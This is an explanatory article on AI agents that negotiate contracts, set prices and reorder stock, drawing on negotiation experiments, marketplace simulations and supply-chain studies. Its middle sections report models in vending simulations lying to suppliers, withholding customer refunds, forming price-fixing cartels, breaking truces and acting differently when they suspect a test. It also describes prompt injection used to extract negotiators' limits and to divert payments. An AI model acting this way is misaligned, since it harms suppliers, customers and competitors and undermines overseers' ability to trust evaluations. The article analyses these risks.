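Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year for pallet wrap, 30 days after each invoice, and has told the software to reopen the contract if plastic gets much cheaper. When that happens, the software checks who at the supplier has the authority to negotiate and invites that person to an online chat.

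The company has set a target of $47,500. Its walk-away price, the highest price at which a deal is still better than none, is $49,000. The software may trade off the price against the payment date, and the company has listed what each is worth. If borrowing costs the company 8% a year, paying $48,000 twenty days early costs it about $210. The last column of the table includes this cost.

| Step | Price | Payment due | Total cost to the company |
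|---|---|---|---|
| Software's opening offer | $46,000 | 30 days | $46,000 |
| Supplier's reply | $50,000 | 30 days | $50,000 |
| Software offers a choice | $47,500 or $47,300 | 30 days or 10 days | About $47,500 either way |
| Supplier's counter-offer | $48,500 | 10 days | $48,713 |
| Software's last offer, which the supplier accepts | $48,000 | 10 days | $48,210 |

In the third step, the two offers are worth the same to the company, so it loses nothing by letting the supplier choose. It also learns what the supplier wants. A small firm that borrows at 15% would gain about $395 from the earlier payment, nearly twice what paying early costs the company. The supplier's counter-offer was already below the walk-away price, but the software made one more offer and saved another $500.

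The company can require a buyer to approve the deal or let the software commit to it. The software then generates the contract, sends it to both sides to sign and updates the company's records. It can also learn from the outcome. In freight negotiations, for example, Pactum's software lowers its opening offers if suppliers tend to accept them.

### A 1% error in 2,000 contracts

MIT Sloan Management Review argues that tools like this are deterministic, "eliminating the possibility of surprise results". But if a limit is wrong, a deterministic system will apply it every time.

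Suppose the company has 2,000 contracts of this size, worth $100 million a year, and someone counts delivery charges twice when calculating the walk-away prices. Every limit is now $500 too high, or about 1%. If 60% of the suppliers bargain until they reach the limit, the company overpays by

2,000 × 0.6 × $500 = $600,000 a year

The remaining suppliers settle below the limit, as the pallet-wrap firm did, so the error costs the company nothing in those deals. The company can recover little of the $600,000 because it can't easily reopen the signed contracts before they expire.

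Nobody reading one of these contracts would notice the extra $500, because prices for similar goods can easily differ by $2,500 on a contract this size, depending on order volumes or delivery distances. The company's own reports might show an average saving of 3%, or $3 million, which would look good even though 3.6% had been possible. The limits all contain the same mistake, so recalculating a few from the original invoices would reveal it, while reading more contracts wouldn't help much.

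Limits that are too low are just as hard to notice, because when the software rejects a good deal, there is no contract to review.

### When language models set the price

At Walmart, the software usually bargains with a person at the supplier. Suppliers could use agents too, and researchers have tested negotiations in which a language model on each side chooses its own offers.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The prompts told buyers not to exceed the budget and sellers not to go below cost, but no software enforced these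 limits.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget as a buyer in about 12% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6%. Six of the nine models did so in less than 3%. As sellers, the models accepted prices below cost in 0.3% to 8% of cases. All of these models are old now, but even a 1% failure rate would mean 20 bad contracts in 2,000.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget early in the conversation. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions in its prompt not to do so unless necessary, and the seller raised the price towards it. Even buyers that stayed within their budgets bargained less when they had more to spend. Across budgets, the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. If an agent treats its limit as money to spend, it could overpay when the limit is 1% too high, even if the supplier never pushes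 the price up to the limit.

Other negotiations never reached a decision. Weak models with low budgets sometimes kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its final price, until they reached the experiment's 30-round limit.

Agents also revealed their limits in a negotiation contest at MIT. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas describes getting agents to disclose roughly how far they would go by asking them to repeat their earlier offers. His agent used prompt injection to learn its opponents' priorities and won the prize for claiming the most value. He concludes that ordinary code should handle the arithmetic and the limits. Pungas is chief information officer of Pactum, which sells such a system, but Zhu and colleagues' results support his advice.

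The contest produced more than 180,000 negotiations, according to PYMNTS. Warm agents did better than ruthless ones, partly because opponents tended to walk away from agents that negotiated only to win.

### Taking the first offer

A buyer's agent may also have to choose among suppliers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase missing even one of these was worth nothing. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, question them, consider their proposals and pay.

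When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. In one test, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when an ordinary search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many the search returned.

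Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Even GPT-4.1, which had the weakest preference, chose the first contractor to reply in 60% of cases and the third in 13%.

Taking the first proposal saves time if the proposals are equally good, but it gets the company a worse deal when the fastest supplier isn't the best. Suppliers that learn about this tendency also have a reason to invest in quick replies instead of lower prices. A company could avoid much of this by holding all bids until a deadline and then showing them to the agent together.

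Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses add manipulative text to their descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. The small models also paid a business more when it displayed fake awards or reviews.

### When one side has a better agent

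Zhu and colleagues found that the side with the weaker model got a worse deal. They compared several pairs of models on 39 negotiations that all the pairs had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1. The difference was larger for sellers. GPT-3.5 took in 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 with the same costs, so its profit must have been more than 14% lower. The average price in these deals was about $1.4 million, so the dollar averages mostly reflect the houses among the items.

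Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) examined the same question using people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one run led to an exchange of goods. Agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

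For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, or about 13% and 12% of the $20.05 average price. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Buyers using the weaker model lost much more here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a used bike has no official retail price to bargain from.

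The agents' instructions mattered less than the model they ran on. Once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on what it earned or paid. Anthropic notes that prompting did affect results in a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, so the finding may not hold elsewhere.

Participants didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales without knowing which models had made them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result.

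With so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so some may well have sensed a difference. But they could compare all four results, while a real customer would see only one. A person who got $38 for a broken bike could not know that another agent could have got $65. A large company can test several agents on the same contracts, but few of its small suppliers could afford to.

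### What fixed limits can prevent

The best argument for delegating small contract negotiations to AI agents is that nobody would otherwise do them. If a buyer costs $60 an hour and needs six hours to negotiate a $10,000 contract, a 3% discount saves $300 but costs $360 to negotiate. Software can hold thousands of these negotiations at once and apply the same rules to every supplier. Even the company with the faulty walk-away prices is better off, because it saves $3 million on contracts where it would otherwise have saved nothing. The argument is much weaker for large contracts, which a person would have negotiated anyway.

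Fixed limits can stop an agent from exceeding its budget or selling below cost, as long as ordinary code checks the price before the deal becomes binding. A cap at the retail price would have prevented the overpayments that Zhu and colleagues found. A limit on the number of rounds ends a deadlock. Companies can also restrict the agent to approved suppliers. Walmart and Maersk already vet suppliers before their online auctions, and the same check would keep an unknown supplier with a fake award from winning a contract.

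Limits do much less to prevent bad deals that fall within them. In the pallet-wrap example, an agent that settles too early or faces a stronger negotiator could pay the walk-away price, $1,500 above its target, without breaking a rule. Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and a purchasing agent with the same habit would often pay the most it was allowed to.

Keeping the walk-away price out of the model's prompt would prevent the model from revealing it, and the code can still reject any offer above that price. But a price limit doesn't control what an agent tells a supplier to get a lower price, and in some simulations agents have lied.

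## Price-fixing and deception in simulated competition

Andon Labs, which put Luna and Mona in charge of real businesses, also tests language models in a simulated one. In 2026, several models in this simulation lied to suppliers, withheld refunds and colluded with competitors. Competitors collude when they keep prices high together, either by agreeing to do so or by learning to do so without an agreement. Competitors who agree on prices form a cartel, which is illegal in the United States and most other countries.

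### The simulated year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. It searches for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The site charges $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

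Andon Labs added difficulties it had met with its real machines. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after making an offer, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Unhappy customers ask for refunds. According to the prompt, only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts, and Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the instructions were to do whatever it takes.

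Vending-Bench Arena puts several models at the same location, each with its own vending machine. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each is scored separately. According to TechFeed, the models in a July round knew that their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. The models could report one another to the management, but every report got the same automated reply and led to no action, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

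### Claude models from February to June

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, finished its year alone with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Inc. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In its review of the year, the model listed "refund avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, although it was ordering from others too. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 Vending-Bench* reports that the supplier cut its prices by 40%.

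In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. That agreement would be a crime between real US companies. Opus 4.6 also lied when it claimed exclusivity. When a competitor ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75%, which many human shopkeepers would do and the law generally allows.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing in Opus 4.8, released in May, than in the previous models, and no cases of the deception seen in them. In one case, Opus 4.8 considered the risk that a competitor would report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It rejected another scheme as risky and probably against the rules, but a model that refuses only to avoid a penalty may well agree when it expects none. Claude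 Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on ethical grounds.

Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7, but honesty explains little of the difference. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left the machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7. It may have paid some of that extra money because it didn't invent rival offers, but a buyer can bargain hard without lying.

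The improvement did not last. Fable 5, released in June, was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

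In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a pricing agreement to a competitor and passing it off as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits may depend more on how easily someone could detect an action than on how much harm the action does.

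### Opus 5 and its successors

In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in a year-long run on its own. In the Arena, it finished second with about $7,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished behind Claude with about $3,200.

Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It later made similar proposals anyway, such as dividing up the products or setting minimum prices.

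Sol broke fewer agreements but still sometimes acted in bad faith. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds over the six games, having reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring them. Sol paid $655. If both totals cover all six games, Opus 5 saved about $108 per game compared with Sol, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance. Real customers could also request a chargeback from their bank, so the same policy could cost a real business more than it saves.

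Andon Labs tested the next group of models in September. Its write-up, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule excludes honest mistakes but probably misses some lies.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Price-fixing in the Arena | Lies to suppliers |
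|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None reported | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six games | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected about 30 times | Yes |

The models in the table each ran a machine alone and had nobody to collude with, so price-fixing can't explain their balances. Lying to suppliers could explain them, but GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, earned the most. Its result shows that a model can do very well in this simulation without deceiving anyone, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell how honesty affects earnings.

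Individual lies did save money, though. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price the current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the $1.00, which saved 35 cents a can. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its purchase history. A company could catch such lies with ordinary software that compares the prices in outgoing emails with its invoices.

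Other models cheated suppliers in different ways. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 saved a policy in its notes not to tell suppliers about duplicate shipments. An agent that saves such a policy will probably follow it for the rest of the year, and anyone who reads only its emails to suppliers won't see the policy.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, says that Fable 5.2 recognized it was in a test and recalled the benchmark's paper. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customer complaints as possible test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It finished 12th with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs thinks caution only partly explains the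 poor result.

### Why undercutting can stop paying

Sol's $2.14 price shows why cartels are hard to maintain, since each member can gain by charging slightly less than the others. Suppose two sellers each pay $1.50 a bottle. Every day, 100 customers buy one bottle each from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge $2.15, each makes 50 × $0.65 = $32.50 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 gets all the customers and makes 100 × $0.64 = $64.

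Now suppose the other seller responds by charging $1.60 for the next two days. The first seller has to match that price or sell nothing, so each makes 50 × $0.10 = $5 a day. Then both return to $2.15.

| What the first seller does | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $2.15 | $32.50 | $32.50 | $32.50 | $97.50 |
| Undercuts, and the rival never responds | $64 | $64 | $64 | $192 |
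| Undercuts, and the rival responds for two days | $64 | $5 | $5 | $74 |

Undercutting brings in an extra $31.50 for each day before the rival responds, and costs $27.50 for each day of punishment. If the rival takes d days to respond and then keeps its price low for t days, undercutting loses money when

$31.50 × d < $27.50 × t

Two days of punishment are enough to deter a seller from undercutting if its rival notices after one day, but it takes nine days of punishment if the rival needs a week to notice. Software that constantly checks competitors' prices therefore makes collusion easier, because a seller who undercuts has less time to profit before the rival responds.

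The threat fails near the end of the year. Nobody can punish a price cut on the last day, and with two days left, undercutting still earns $64 + $5 = $69, compared with $65 for staying at $2.15. A seller who expects this may cut its price even earlier, and in theory this can continue until sellers undercut from the first day. Real shops rarely have a fixed closing date, so this problem affects them less.

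### Collusion without messages

The two sellers in this example don't have to communicate, because each only has to learn that a price cut will lead to a price war. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can discover this on their own.

The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table estimating the profit from each action in each situation. In the main experiment, two programs repeatedly chose from 15 prices and received as input only the prices both had charged in the previous round. At first they often chose at random. After each round, each program updated its table based on the profit it had made, and over time it chose the prices that had worked best more often. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

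To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit, π, with the profit under normal competition, πN, and the profit the sellers would make if they acted as a single monopolist, πM:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs reached about 0.85. In the bottle example, if each seller makes $5 a day under competition and $32.50 in a cartel, 0.85 would mean a profit of about $28 a day each.

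High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting attracts customers. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the earlier price over the next few rounds. The initial cut was usually unprofitable for the program that made it. Δ fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, so adding competitors reduced the effect but did not remove it.

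The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their strategies, which would take centuries at one price a day. Language models can do so much faster, perhaps because their training data includes text about price wars. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents running on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from earlier rounds, then set a new price. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could not exchange messages, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level.

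Small differences in the prompt affected prices. One version told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while the other reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually brings in more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first. A manager could easily write the first instruction without thinking about competitors. In their notes, the agents also expressed concern about starting a price war, and the researchers found evidence that this concern helped keep prices high.

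NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* reports that, in one of Andon Labs' simulations, Fable 5 refused a competitor's invitation to fix prices but reasoned privately that matching the competitor's higher prices would probably earn everyone the most. Someone who read only its messages would have thought it was behaving well. Preventing a pricing agent from contacting competitors would have stopped Opus 4.6's cartel, but would not have kept Fable 5 from matching a competitor's prices. A company could also test its agent against a simulated competitor that keeps its price high, to see whether the agent ever undercuts it.

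### Did the prompt ask for it?

An obvious objection to Andon Labs' results is that the prompt encourages ruthlessness. A model that is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and sees no penalty for withholding refunds, may reasonably conclude that its principal wants it to withhold them. On this view, the models followed their instructions, and whoever wrote the prompt is at fault.

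This objection has some merit, but other models given the same kind of goal behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and Opus 5.5 turned down collusion about thirty times. Nothing in the prompt suspended the law either, and most employees told to do whatever it takes to hit a sales target would not think they were allowed to form a cartel. Fable 5 acknowledged that price-fixing was illegal before considering it.

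Agents can also collude without such an aggressive prompt. In *Emergent price-fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested used a messaging channel to agree on minimum prices, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. Some also took turns winning profitable trades.

Clearer instructions might still help a great deal. TechRepublic reports that in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI managers treat other AI agents, an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. A company could tell its agent not to discuss prices with competitors or invent offers. But as with Mona's emails, an instruction works only if the agent remembers and follows it.

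### Do the models know it is a simulation?

The second objection is that the models may know that the people they deal with aren't real. People lie and betray each other in board games without being dishonest in ordinary life. When Fable 5 considered not paying a customer, it reasoned that customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports an Andon Labs co-founder's reply that people playing a video game know it is a game, but it is less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality, or that knowing the difference would restrain them. An agent running a real shop works through emails, stock records and payment tools, as it would in a simulation, so one that mistook the shop for a simulation could do real harm.

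A model can also behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the effect of adding one line telling the model that the environment measured behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%, but made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task and took only a few days, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But if models cheat less when they think someone is measuring their behaviour, a simulation could understate how much they would cheat in a real business.

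The two effects work in opposite directions, and the final bank balance doesn't show which is stronger. Comparing runs where the model mentions the simulation with runs where it doesn't would help a little, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. A better experiment would vary the clues that the business is simulated and keep the business itself the same.

### Anthropic's own audits

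TechFeed reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. This claim and Andon Labs' results could both be correct, though they seem to conflict, because Anthropic's figure is a rate across many situations, while the Arena is one long competition with a single goal. If competitive selling made up 1% of an audit and a model deceived someone every time, those cases would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. According to Retail Systems, Andon Labs also saw worse behaviour in the Arena than when models ran a machine alone.

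The audits have the same problem with test awareness as the simulations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in 32% of the audit transcripts for Opus 5, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. For the newer Mythos 5.2, the figure was 43%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or whether the change is for better or worse. The Arena is the closer comparison for a company that wants an agent to set prices or bargain with suppliers, even if the audits cover more of what the model does.

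### Evidence from real markets

The best evidence that pricing software can raise prices in a real market comes from German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as more frequent adjustments. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. A 2020 version of the study put the increase at 28% in two-station markets where both adopted.

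If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which would fit programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers couldn't see the programs' rules or exclude every other explanation.

People have also used software to maintain cartels they had formed themselves. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. The sellers had used pricing software to carry out their agreement.

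None of these programs were language models. There is better real-world evidence that language models deceive people than that they fix prices. For example, Mona sent emails in employees' names.

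## Reordering along a supply chain

A purchasing agent's mistaken reorder can affect companies all along a supply chain, whereas the loss from overpaying a supplier usually stays with the agent's own company. The supplier may take a large order as a sign of strong demand and order more from its own suppliers. AI agents already do much of the paperwork of moving goods, but most evidence on what happens when they decide how much to order comes from simulations.

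### What agents do in live supply chains

C.H. Robinson, a US company that arranges freight transport, has more than 30 AI agents that quote prices, process orders, classify freight, book appointments and track shipments. Some also handle missed pickups. By the company's count, the agents have completed over 3 million tasks. Many requests arrive as ordinary emails, which conventional software handles badly. According to Microsoft, whose AI services it uses, C.H. Robinson first automated its replies to emailed price requests and then moved on to emailed orders and appointments.

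These totals don't show which actions run without a person's approval. The quoting agent produces a price in 32 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to check it, so most quotes probably go straight to the customer. C.H. Robinson also advertises reordering as part of its service, but its published totals are for shipping tasks. Few of the large US retailers in the PYMNTS survey let agents execute anything, so unsupervised reordering is probably still rare among them.

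C.H. Robinson analyzed its truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 and found that goods reached the market 11% faster on average when AI handled the orders and appointments, a relationship it calls statistically significant. The agents may have received simpler shipments, though, in which case the 11% figure would overstate their effect.

### How small changes in demand grow

In the bullwhip effect, orders swing more widely at each step from retailer to wholesaler to factory. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after studying orders for Pampers nappies, according to *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. Families bought nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders varied considerably, and the orders that reached Procter & Gamble varied even more.

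Management students learn about the effect by playing the beer game, an exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much beer to order from the next stage up, and the factory decides how much to brew. Deliveries take about two weeks, the players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The team tries to minimize the total cost of unsold stock and late orders.

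Players often forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received and order it again, much as Mona did with napkins at Andon Café.

Orders can swing even if every player keeps perfect records. Suppose a retailer forecasts demand by averaging sales over the past p weeks and keeps a target stock of L times that average. L measures the delivery delay, so an order placed at the end of week 1 arrives at the start of week 1 + L. Each week the retailer replaces what it sold and adjusts for any change in the target. The newest week enters the average and the oldest drops out, so

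order = (1 + L/p) × newest week's sales − (L/p) × sales in the week that drops out

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the orders is the variance of sales multiplied by (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)². This gives the bound in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, which Chen and colleagues published in 2000:

Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. Suppose customers usually buy 100 boxes a week but buy 150 one week. The five-week average rises from 100 to 110 and the target from 200 to 220, so the retailer orders 170. If the other stages use the same rule, the wholesaler orders 198, the distributor orders 237 and the factory makes 292, which is 192 more than usual, although customers bought only 50 more. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, and the retailer orders only 80.

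Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* extends the bound to longer chains. If each stage sees only the orders from the stage below, the ratios multiply, so after four stages the variance of orders is at least 2.12⁴, or about 20, times that of customer demand. If all four stages follow this exact rule, the multiple is higher, about 38, because each stage reacts both to the large order and to the small one five weeks later.

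If every stage also receives the retailer's forecast, the figure falls to about 9.3. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five would cut the ratio to 1.22 per stage, but the company would take longer to notice a lasting change in demand. If a retailer never changes its target, it orders what it sold and the effect disappears.

The calculation assumes that delivery times are fixed, average demand is stable and companies can return excess stock for free. The last assumption is unrealistic, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that it made little difference. The bound also covers only forecasting and delivery delays. Ordering in large batches, price promotions and expected shortages can add to the swings.

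### Language models against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with language models and compared the models' costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. In some versions, they also told every agent what customers had bought that week and gave each agent a fixed budget for its orders.

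| Players | Total cost over 20 weeks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Student teams, mean | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 |
| Student teams, median | 1,735 |
| GPT-5 mini with demand data and a budget | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with demand data and a budget | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 |
| Best student team | 696 |
| Small Qwen model with demand data and a budget | 652 |

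The best agents cost 80% less than the average student team, an improvement on the 67% that the same researchers reported in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025). But four or five disastrous games raise the students' average. Compared with the median team, the best agents saved about 62%, and GPT-5 mini without any help did worse than the median. The students' average also leaves out a twelfth team, which ran up costs of 208,920, so people can fail spectacularly at this game too. (The paper calls the Qwen model Qwen-3 4B in its text and Qwen2.5 3B in its results.)

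The agents' results also varied widely between runs. Over 30 runs of a 25-week game, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. The Qwen model averaged 1,585, with a worst run of 2,847. Its orders still varied between runs when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused this. A slightly different order early in the game changes the stock that every later decision depends on, and the differences tend to grow over time and towards the factory.

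Asking the Qwen model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't solve the problem. A spending limit of twice total customer demand worked much better, reducing the average cost by 22% and the worst by 45%. Training the model on simulated games reduced the average cost to 952 and the worst to 1,353.

That training used the experience of all four stages. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. In a real supply chain, the stages often belong to different companies, and each company would have reason to train its agent to lower its own costs.

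### Agents against a simple formula

Student teams are a fairly easy standard to beat, and a company can also calculate its orders with a formula. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) compared four recent models with a textbook rule that orders up to a fixed target, in a simulated supply chain with an import port. In normal weather, costs were between 4% and 77% higher with the models than with the rule. All four models led to lower costs than a second rule, which imitated how people play the beer game.

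The textbook rule had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it to this chain and average demand never changed. Companies rarely know demand that well, and an agent might do better when a product suddenly becomes popular. But where demand is stable and well understood, companies have little reason to pay for a language model that does slightly worse than the rule.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, on a four-company supply chain. Without disruptions, the variance of orders at the top of the chain was 130 times that of customer demand with DeepSeek, 52 times with GLM and 13 times with Luna. It was 41 times with a textbook rule that updated its forecast.

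Much of the swing came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, then placed several large orders. Batching can save money when each order carries a fixed fee, but the game charged none. The swings continued even though the agents posted messages about their stock, orders and forecasts.

Amar then repeated some games with the same demand and settings. In one game with a fire at the supplier's plant, Luna's ratio at the top of the chain was 8 in one run and 134 in another. The experiment used only three demand patterns for each condition, so it can't show which model handles a fire best. A company that tested its agents only once might see a calm year and conclude that they were safe.

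Technical failures, not the models' judgement, caused some of the missing orders in Amar's first runs. Of the 288 calls to DeepSeek, 22 failed, and the software treated each failure as a decision to order nothing. In a real warehouse, the same fault could leave shelves empty. The software should alert someone when an agent doesn't answer.

Older models had similar problems. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found the bullwhip effect in all five models it tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest swings, even though it was the only model to avoid a common human bias in a separate one-time stocking decision. Testing an agent on single orders may therefore reveal little about how it will behave in a supply chain. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that agents, like people, give too little weight to stock already on its way.

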